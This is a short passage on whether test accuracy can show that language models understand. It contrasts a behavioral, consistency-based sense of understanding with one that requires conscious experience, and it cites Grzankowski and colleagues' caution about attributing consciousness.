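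Even a complete set of test results might not settle whether a model *understands*. Accuracy gaps are evidence about understanding if it means using the relevant facts consistently and in new situations, but if it also requires conscious experience, no accuracy gap could show whether it is present. Grzankowski and colleagues think we can sometimes attribute knowledge and beliefs to language models based on their behavior, but recommend much more caution about consciousness.
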